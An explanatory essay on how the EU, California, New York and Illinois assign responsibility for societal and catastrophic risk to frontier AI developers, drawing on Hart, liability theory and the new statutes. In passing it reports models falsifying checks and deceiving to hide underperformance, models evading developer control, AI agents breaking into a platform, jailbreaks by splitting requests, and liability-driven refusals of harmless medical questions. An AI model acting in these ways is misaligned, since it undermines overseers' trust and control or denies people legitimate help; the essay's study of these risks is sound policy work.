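# Assigning responsibility for societal risk to frontier AI developers

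## What it means to make an AI developer responsible

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, governments have moved from asking these companies for promises to placing legal duties on them. Many of the new duties concern societal risk, meaning the chance of harm to many people or to shared institutions such as hospitals and elections. Societal risk does not include the risk that a chatbot misleads one customer or that the company loses money. People who agree that developers should be "responsible" for societal risk can still want different things, because the word has several senses and the law treats each differently.

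### Frontier models and how they reach people

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry or operating a computer. To make one, a developer runs a very large body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes those numbers to improve the model's predictions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, so only a limited number of companies can do it.

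The frontier is harder to define. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. They exclude narrow systems, such as one that predicts how toxic a chemical is, because more targeted rules would suit those better, and they concede that their definition is too loose for a statute. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes specialised models and the systems that other people build around a model. It also rejects any fixed numerical threshold because the frontier keeps moving.

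A developer can make a model available to the public in several ways. It can run its own chatbot. It can sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Or it can publish the model's parameters (its "weights") for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. In the last two cases, users often get the model through other companies, which may adapt it or build it into products the developer never sees.

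Suppose a developer sells API access to a model and a small software firm builds a coding assistant on it. Someone unknown to both companies subscribes to the assistant. He splits a request for attack software into harmless-looking pieces, combines the answers, and uses the result to shut down a hospital's network for a week. The case is invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that users can still sometimes get round safeguards by breaking a request into smaller steps.

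### Why laws count computation

Lawmakers in the EU and officials in the US chose training compute as a stand-in for how dangerous an AI model is when deciding which models deserve attention. Nobody can measure the danger itself well, least of all before the model exists. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point.

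Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the scale in *Training Compute Thresholds* with the Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI developers have used. One A100 can carry out 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take roughly 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because real training runs never keep every chip at full speed.

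Their argument for using compute starts from scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction errors fall as its developer spends more compute on training. Fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities. Greater abilities raise the stakes in two ways: a misuser can do more with the model, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures cost more. The remaining reasons are practical ones:

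- A developer can calculate the figure cheaply, and can estimate it before training begins.
- The company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets.
- Cutting the figure to escape a rule generally makes the model worse.
- The figure tracks cost, so a threshold spares small firms.

Direct tests of what a model can do come closer to the danger, but they arrive too late to serve as a first filter.

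Training compute was always a crude filter, and it has become cruder. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that techniques that developers apply after the main training run could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Yet fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically added only about 1% to the compute count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that by early 2026 improvements were coming increasingly from such techniques and from extra computation while the model is in use. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. None of the three regimes Ansari compared (in the EU, the US and the UK) attached any duty to computation at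 the point of use, and the US order has since been revoked. Ansari would keep training compute as a first screen, as Heim and Koessler intended. That seems right, because a regulator can use the figure to decide which developers to question, but can learn rather little from it about how dangerous a model is.

### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart named four senses of "responsibility" and illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job (role-responsibility). He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane (capacity-responsibility). The courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the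 loss of life and property (liability-responsibility). Karin Boxer quotes and examines the story in a chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by Pulman.

The list needs two changes to fit AI companies. Sanity can be dropped, since nobody doubts that the people who run these companies have ordinary mental capacities. Liability should be split. *Role Responsibility* (Cane, 2016) divides it into attribution, accountability and liability proper. Accountability, or answerability, means having to give an account of oneself, and it should be listed separately because so much regulation consists of it. The resulting four senses are causation, duty, answerability and liability.

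Causation is the easiest to establish. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts Hart's scheme to AI, suggests a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the result. In the hospital case, the set includes the stranger's intent, the model's answers, the assistant's weak checks and probably some flaw in the hospital's own software. Without the model's answers, that particular set would not have been enough, so the developer is a cause, as are several other parties. The developer would still be a cause if the stranger could have found the same code elsewhere, though that would bear on how much difference the model made.

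Things can also be responsible in the sense of being causes, as the winter storms were in the account Hart's captain always gave. The model itself can be responsible for the attack only in this sense. Porter and colleagues point out that an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so it can have tasks but not duties or debts. Establishing that the model caused the attack would therefore not settle any of the questions a court would want to ask.

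A duty is forward-looking and attaches to a role. Hart understood roles loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a responsibility. A statute can create such a role for whoever trains a frontier model. Hart also suspected that people reserve the word "responsibility" for duties that need care over a long period. On this view, a soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter doesn't have a responsibility in the way a captain does. The developer's duty in the hospital case also needs sustained care. The developer might have to test the model for hacking ability before release, train it to refuse certain requests, and afterwards watch for customers who assemble an attack piece by piece. If it does none of this, it has failed in its duty even if no attack ever happens.

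Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. A duty to prevent all misuse would not be achievable, because users still get round safeguards, but a duty to test models and act on the results could be. Duties can also conflict inside companies. An engineer responsible for shipping on time and for holding back an unsafe model may be unable to do both.

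To be answerable, a developer must have someone to answer to. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the forum could be a regulator who asks the developer, before any attack has happened, which tests it ran for hacking ability, what they found, and why it released the model anyway. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also treats explaining one's conduct and facing consequences as separate steps, and a developer with a good answer may face no consequences.

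Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Hart concentrated too much on blame and so undervalued the act of answering for what one did. Gardner says people can answer for an action by justifying it, which means showing that they had good enough reasons for it, or by excusing it, which means admitting the mistake and showing that they had good reasons for the state of mind that led to it. He is writing about human beings, but his criticism also applies well to AI regulation, because a regulator who knows little about a new model learns from the developer's explanation whether or not anyone is at fault.

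Liability means having to pay compensation or being open to punishment, and it is usually the hardest of the four to establish. Porter and colleagues set out the standard conditions for it in common-law countries such as England and the US. A criminal conviction generally requires forbidden conduct together with intention, recklessness or knowledge, and the stranger is far more likely than the developer to meet those conditions. To win compensation in negligence, the hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the damage, and that the duty covered this kind of damage. The hospital never dealt with the developer, so even the existence of a duty of care is open to dispute.

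Porter and colleagues add that liability is always backward-looking because it requires an actual harm. That is true of compensation but not of every penalty. A regulator with the right powers can fine a company for skipping a required test even when nothing has gone wrong, just as drivers can be fined for speeding on an empty road.

A developer can be responsible in some of these four senses and not in others. A careful developer whose model still helps the stranger has contributed to the harm but done its duty. It will have to explain itself but may not be liable. If a developer is careless but nobody misuses its model, it has breached its duty without causing harm. Safety regulation relies mainly on duty and answerability because these apply before anyone is hurt. Causation matters mostly to investigators and courts afterwards, and liability gives developers their reason to take the other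 duties seriously.

### What the duty is about

Describing a duty to prevent harm requires three terms from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. In the hospital case, the hazard is the model's ability to produce attack software. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, which here means how often strangers will use that ability and how much damage they will do. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the hazards or about the likelihood or severity of harm, as when nobody has reliable figures for how many attacks a model will make possible.

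The risk from frontier models is highly uncertain. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should look for. A developer can therefore know from testing its model's capabilities that a hazard exists, but have no defensible numerical estimate of the risk.

### From pledges to law

The first commitments were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies made safety pledges at the White House, and that September developers began to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they find and limit severe risks. On 21 May 2024 the UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which sixteen companies had accepted and four more joined later. The most demanding promises, which the law firm Freshfields picked out in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, were that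 each company would state the level at which it considered a risk "intolerable" and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. The Seoul text, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, describes the signatories as "accountable" for safe development, but the means it lists under that heading are internal, such as assigning roles and resources. Companies also promised some transparency to outsiders, but they did not accept a forum in Bovens's sense, with the power to question them and impose consequences.

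Legal duties came next. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, on 2 August 2026. In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted by METR. Companies had previously adopted this practice voluntarily. New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois after that.

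## Which risks to society the laws count

The EU and three US states now make developers responsible for societal risk, but they define it differently. The EU's definition could cover almost any large harm to society from the most capable models. California's definition, which New York and Illinois copied, is much narrower. It covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage above a fixed amount, and only when they result from a single incident in which a model did one of a few listed things.

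### One disaster or many accidents

Engineers who assess chemical plants and dams used the term "societal risk" long before anyone applied it to AI. They use it to describe how often accidents kill many people at once, and write it as F(N), the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. They contrast it with individual risk, the probability that a particular person, such as someone who lives beside a plant, will die in an accident there in a given year.

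Suppose 1,000 people live around each of two plants, and everyone in each group is equally exposed. On average, an explosion at Plant A kills 100 of its neighbors once every 1,000 years, and a small accident at Plant B kills one of its neighbors every ten years.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per year that kill 1 or more, F(1) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Accidents per year that kill 100 or more, F(100) | 0.001 | 0 |
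| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yearly risk to each resident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding up F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on gives the expected deaths per year. The sum is 100 terms of 0.001 for Plant A and a single term of 0.1 for Plant B, so both come to 0.1. A resident who cares only about their own survival therefore has no reason to prefer either plant. The local hospital would cope better with Plant B, because it can treat one casualty every ten years but not 100 in an afternoon. For the same reason, some safety regulators limit F(N) separately from the risk to each resident.

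AI policy uses "societal risk" more loosely, to include damage to institutions that death counts don't measure. Societal risk is easy to confuse with product risk, where a product injures its users or people nearby, and with business risk, where the company loses money, customers or reputation. In the invented case from the previous section, where a stranger used a coding assistant to shut down a hospital's network, the assistant did what its paying user wanted. The hospital was not a customer, and if no investigator traced the code, the developer might lose nothing. So the product risk and the business risk could both be small while the risk to society was large.

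### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's term is "systemic risk". The appendices to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code from 2025 that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, reproduce the Act's definition. Article 3(65) has four parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 3(64), these are capabilities that equal or exceed those of the most advanced models.
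- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- The impact comes from the models' "reach", or from harm that has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable". The harm may be to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or "the society as a whole".
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model and on to their customers.

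The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of financial damage, and the harm need not come from a single event. Its first part, which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, excludes the most risks. If an older or smaller model could do the same damage, a developer can argue that the risk does not meet this requirement.

The Code adds six features that help show a risk is systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, outpace the safeguards against it, set off further risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people do disproportionate harm. Speed therefore counts towards calling a risk systemic, but a slow harm can also qualify.

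A developer that signs the Code has to identify risks in two ways. It draws up its own list, starting from the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65), and works out which of the risks on it are systemic and come from its model. The examples it must draw on include major accidents, discrimination, public mental health, economic security, the environment, "non-human welfare" and concentration of power. Four further risks leave the developer no such choice, because every signatory must assess them:

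- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

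For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code covers models that significantly lower the skill an attacker needs as well as those that make an attack more damaging. The hospital case is the kind of attack the cyber category is meant to cover, though it is debatable whether an attack on a single hospital is "large-scale".

### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to either the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws.

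The harm must also arise "from a single incident", and in that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
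- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The act excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose model). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

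The hospital case would fall outside this definition even if 60 patients died. The stranger assembled and launched the attack himself, so a human directed it throughout. He was not building one of the listed weapons, and the model never escaped anyone's control. SB 53 therefore covers a model that helps a human attacker with biological weapons, but it covers a model used in a cyberattack only if the model acts more or less alone. How much a human has to do for oversight to be "meaningful" is an open question, and an important one now that attackers can give AI agents long tasks and check on them occasionally.

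New York's original act used the term "critical harm", which required at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its causal test was also stricter. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Legislators then replaced both with California's definition. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches SB 53 on every element, including the exclusions. A separate section provides that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. Without such a rule, a fall in share prices after an AI incident could meet the $1 billion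 threshold by itself.

The governor of Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same threshold, three routes and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, and notes that the Illinois law and New York's amended one take effect on 1 January 2027.

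The exact number 50 has limited significance, because the figure changed during the legislative process and may change again. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of the California bill with a threshold of more than 100 deaths.

### California's proposed changes

On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads that committee, introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1). *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the bill would lower the threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *RTFB* that the bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI fully automating AI research and development,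 which could set off an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in what AI can do.

Adding self-improvement changes the kind of risk the law counts. SB 53 starts with victims and damage, then considers what the model did to cause them. A model that designs its own successor has not hurt anyone by doing so, but people fear what might follow. The EU's Code covered self-improvement earlier, by listing it as a way loss of control could come about, along with models that create or improve other AI systems on their own.

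Much of the pressure for a lower threshold comes from events in 2026. That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for telling the government. The uncertainty comes from SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which determines what developers must report. A loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, an incident can qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in at a software platform might involve neither. AB 1 would make such incidents reportable.

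All of the state definitions could lose force under a draft bill in Congress. The bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

### Four hard cases

Suppose that fake recordings become so good and so common that, over ten years, jurors and voters stop believing genuine ones. This loss of trust would have no specific date or identifiable victims, so it would not count as a catastrophic risk in any of the three states. It could be a systemic risk in the EU, because the Code lists democratic processes among the things a model might endanger. But convincing fakes do not require the most advanced general-purpose model. If cheaper tools make them equally well, a developer could reasonably argue that the risk is not specific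 to high-impact capabilities and therefore not systemic. The compulsory assessment of harmful manipulation would not clearly cover it either, because that category concerns strategic campaigns, and millions of pranks, adverts and small lies can also erode trust.

Mass job loss fits the EU definition better. More capable models can replace more kinds of work, so the risk grows at the frontier, and the Code's examples include economic security. But mass job loss is not one of the four compulsory risks, so whether it gets a full assessment depends on the developer's analysis. SB 53 does not cover it, even if the lost wages run to trillions of dollars. A future wage is not obviously "property", layoffs at thousands of employers are not one incident, and replacing a worker is neither a crime nor an escape from control.

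The next hypothetical case is 10,000 unrelated frauds in which unsupervised AI agents trick people out of $200,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, and SB 53 lists theft by false pretence among the routes to harm it covers. But the threshold applies to a single incident, and each fraud reaches only one five-thousandth of it. As with Plant B, many small harms add up to a large total. If one criminal group had run all 10,000 frauds as a single operation, a prosecutor could try to call it one incident, since SB 53 does not define the phrase. The EU definition avoids this problem because it covers harm that spreads at scale. The frauds could count as a systemic risk if they depend on abilities that only the most advanced models have, such as keeping up a tailored deception for weeks. They might also count as harmful manipulation, although that category seems to have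 been written more for propaganda than for theft.

Whether an incident with 49 victims involved a catastrophic risk depends on what the developer could have foreseen. If a model's help with a nerve agent could foreseeably have killed 500 people, the risk was catastrophic even though luck kept the toll to 49. If 49 was the worst that anyone could have expected, and the property damage stayed under $1 billion, it was not. Reporting follows the separate rule for incidents, which covers a loss of control that injures even one person. In the EU the number of victims has no legal significance, and an attack with a chemical weapon belongs to a compulsory category. In California, AB 1 would make this incident count by lowering the threshold to one, assuming the routes stay broadly as they are. The law would then rely almost entirely on the list of routes to separate catastrophes from ordinary accidents.

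### Should diffuse harms count?

One argument for counting diffuse harms is that they can be large. It is hard to justify treating $2 billion in losses to fraud victims as less important than $1.1 billion lost in an afternoon. Some diffuse harms also have no other legal remedy. A person injured by a product can sue, but nobody can sue over a general decline in trust, because no individual has suffered a loss that a court could measure. Harms to fundamental rights can be similarly hard to measure. If a widely used model marks down job applicants from one ethnic group, each of them loses one interview and may never find out. Together they lose a great deal, but counting deaths or dollars would not capture that loss.

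A more technical argument seems the strongest. The distinction between one disaster and many accidents works well for chemical plants because small accidents at different plants usually have different causes. But a frontier model is built into thousands of products, so one flaw can cause thousands of harms that look unrelated. The developer could have prevented all of them by fixing that flaw.

Supporters of a short list can answer that a company must be able to carry out any duty it is given, which is one of the conditions Porter and colleagues set. A developer can test whether its model gives useful help with a pathogen. No comparable test shows how much a model will reduce trust in evidence, and the effect of AI on employment depends on employers, interest rates and tax policy as well as on the model. An incident also has a date and a place from which investigators can start.

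A long list of risks can also give a company conflicting goals. The Code's examples include risks to freedom of expression and risks from false content, but the obvious way to reduce false content is to restrict what people can say with a model. Many people would rather not have a private company decide how to balance the two for a whole society.

A harm left out of these definitions can still be illegal under other laws. Most state AI laws and proposals address issues such as bias and discrimination, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, and New York's act expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. This answers the worry about discrimination fairly well, but it does much less to answer the worry about trust in evidence, which no other law clearly protects.

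A narrow definition also limits the evidence about AI risks available for later policy, and Ziosi and co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to produce such evidence. The definition of catastrophic risk determines much of what developers must assess and disclose, so a state that leaves out diffuse harms will learn less about them and be poorly placed to judge later whether it was right to exclude them.

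The Code makes four risks compulsory and leaves a wider list more to the developer's judgement, which is a reasonable compromise. Its weak point is that a company has little incentive to find that its own model threatens economic security. The state definitions are right to concentrate on severe and traceable events, but they leave out some, such as a human-directed attack on a hospital that kills 60 people, or ten thousand frauds that exploit the same flaw in one model. A law could include such frauds without covering every diffuse harm by adding together the losses that share a cause within the developer's control.

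## The case for placing the duty on developers, and the objections

The EU and the three US states disagree about which harms count, but all four place a duty to deal with them on the company that trains the model. The case for choosing developers has five premises:

1. Developers create the risk.
2. Developers know more about it than anyone else does.
3. Developers can reduce it at the lowest cost.
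4. Developers collect the profits while other people bear much of the harm.
5. Making developers pay after a disaster is not enough to prevent it.

Anyone who accepts all of these claims has good reason to give developers a duty to prevent harm. The claim about compensation after harm occurs matters most, because someone could accept all the others and still rely on lawsuits alone.

### Misuse by someone else

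A developer that releases a model is one cause of the new harms the model makes possible. One objection is that misuse is the user's act. In the hospital case, it was the stranger, not the developer, who chose to attack the hospital. Companies that sell ordinary goods are rarely held responsible for their customers' wrongdoing. For example, US courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to find out whether buyers hold valid driving licences, as the law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and rob it. It would be strange to make the developer pay for the theft merely because its model taught programming well.

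The example shows that developers should not pay for every misuse, but not that they can ignore misuse. Ramakrishnan calls the view that they should never be liable for it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". Some companies already have to guard against other people's crimes. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' own security was inadequate.

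Guns are a harder comparison, because a 2005 US federal law shields gunmakers from liability for crimes committed with their products. The law professor Gabriel Weil replies in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block some uses and allow others. This is a good answer for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. It is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. It is also weaker for skills such as finding software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do. The premise therefore supports a duty to take reasonable precautions against misuse, and those precautions will depend on how the developer releases the model.

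### What developers know

A developer sees a model's training data, early versions and internal test results before anyone else. According to Ramakrishnan, companies told the evaluation organisation METR that they had seen their models falsify checks and practise "deliberate deception aimed at hiding underperformance". People who use only the finished product would struggle to discover such behaviour.

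Critics object, largely correctly, that the companies do not understand their own models. Training produces a model's abilities without anyone designing them one by one, and Weil describes AI safety as a set of unsolved technical problems. But the premise is only that developers understand their models better than anyone else does, and regulators, customers and hospitals understand them even less. Developers can also learn more, because research into a model's inner workings generally requires access to its weights, which outsiders lack unless the developer publishes them.

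If research does not settle whether a model is safe, the developer can still wait. Weil argues that waiting may be the responsible course when the best available safeguards are not good enough. A surgeon who does not understand a new procedure has a reason not to perform it yet, and a developer who does not understand a model has the same kind of reason to hold it back. The objection rules out a duty to guarantee safety, but not a duty to investigate and to hold a model back when the results are bad or unclear.

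### The cheapest way to prevent harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100,000 of damage a year to a nearby household. If a filter costs $60,000 a year and moving the household costs the equivalent of $20,000, the household is the cheapest cost avoider. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* uses a factory and a household to show how far the idea can depart from ordinary views about fault, since the household was not bothering anyone.

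The cheapest cost avoider principle favours placing the duty on developers wherever one change to a model prevents harm in many places. Suppose 5,000 hospitals could each spend $200,000 on better defences against AI-assisted attacks, a total of $1 billion, and the developer could stop the same attacks with $50 million of monitoring. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider by a factor of 20. But if one hospital left a known flaw open for a year when it could have fixed it in an afternoon, that hospital was the cheapest cost avoider for any attack that used the flaw. The principle can therefore support duties on several parties at once.

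A developer may still be responsible for its model after others modify it. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a US Supreme Court case about a company that made turbines without insulation. Another manufacturer added parts containing asbestos, which exposed workers to it. The court held that the turbine maker could be responsible for failing to warn of a danger it had reason to know about, partly because it was often better placed than the parts maker to give the warning. Sharkey suggests that, by analogy, the developer of an image generator may have to add safeguards once it learns that users are retraining the model to make sexual images of children.

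Supporters of use-based regulation think developers are the wrong place to put the duty. A model's capabilities depend on the software, tools and data that other companies connect to it, and the harm depends on where they use it. The same model can write birthday poems or help run a power grid. These supporters want lawmakers to regulate the grid operator, the bank or the clinic, and leave developers free to experiment. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has similarly argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying model.

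Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) answer this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They accept that safety often depends on the system around a model, but argue that dangerous tendencies such as deception can arise during training, and that the companies that later use the model have little ability to detect them. A rule about uses makes especially little sense when the danger is that a model will defraud its own user. Lawmakers writing such a rule would also have to predict how the technology will be used, which its developers can't do.

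Regulating uses can also be more burdensome. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected important decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its wording was so broad that a company might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media.

Their reply works well for dangers already in the model when a customer receives it, but less well for dangers that come from the setting where it is used. A clinic that uses a general-purpose model for diagnosis should check how it performs on the clinic's own patients, which the developer cannot do from a distance. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for some rules about uses, but such rules would add little in the hospital case because the stranger's use of the model was already a crime.

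### Profits, spillovers and small firms

When a developer decides whether to spend another month on testing, it considers the sales it would lose. Unless the law intervenes, it has much less financial reason to consider injuries to people who aren't its customers. Economists call such costs externalities. Competition between developers adds to the pressure to release early.

The benefits of AI spill over to other people too, and this is Ramakrishnan's main argument against holding developers liable for every harm. A company that bears all the costs of its product but captures only part of the benefits will be too cautious. Suppose a developer has to pay whenever someone uses its model's advice on safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves. It would then have a financial reason to make the model refuse such questions, including those from a parent with a feverish child. Weil answers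 that governments can subsidise socially valuable kinds of AI development. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about medicine doses, because refusing would still save it money. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger, and it is a reason to prefer a duty of reasonable care to a duty to pay for every harm, though the benefits that strangers receive do not compensate the people who get hurt.

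Another objection is that any duty entrenches large firms. Google can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than a start-up can, so a rule meant to restrain the largest companies could protect them from new rivals. The usual remedy is to exempt small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, a law that covers only companies spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A $20 million safety programme would take up 2% of a $1 billion budget. The exemption answers the objection for duties such as testing and reporting. It helps less with a requirement to hold enough money or insurance to pay for a disaster, because that cost depends on how much harm a model might do, not on the size of the company.

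### Liability or regulation

Liability makes a company pay after harm occurs, while safety regulation requires precautions beforehand. The two main liability rules are negligence, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, where it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. US courts reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

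In simple conditions, liability works well without a regulator. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes a company that spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company bears that total on average, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, it chooses the same level if courts set the standard there, because meeting the standard frees it from paying for the harm.

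The rules differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it may do too much of the activity. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court might examine which tests a developer ran before release without asking whether the developer should have built the model at all.

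Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

- **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage when companies know more than the state about the risk, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed what the company owns.
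- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Regulation has the advantage when victims may be unable to identify who harmed them, or to prove it.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm. Once a case starts, though, it is expensive. Estimates that Shavell cites put the costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Developers know more about frontier AI than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. This complicates the case for regulation, which also relies on developers' superior knowledge. A regulator that dictated technical details to OpenAI would probably get many of them wrong, but a law can instead require a company to use its own knowledge to find and control risks. Two other factors favour regulation. A developer may escape a lawsuit, because an attacker can combine several models and leave little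 trace of which one helped. A developer may also be unable to pay for the harm, and this is the most important factor for the largest harms.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only what it has, so it may build a plant it should not and then spend too little on safety.

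The gap could be much wider for AI. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. These numbers are invented, since nobody can measure the real ones.

| | Calculation | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.1% × $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected payment by the developer | 0.1% × $200 billion | $0.2 billion |

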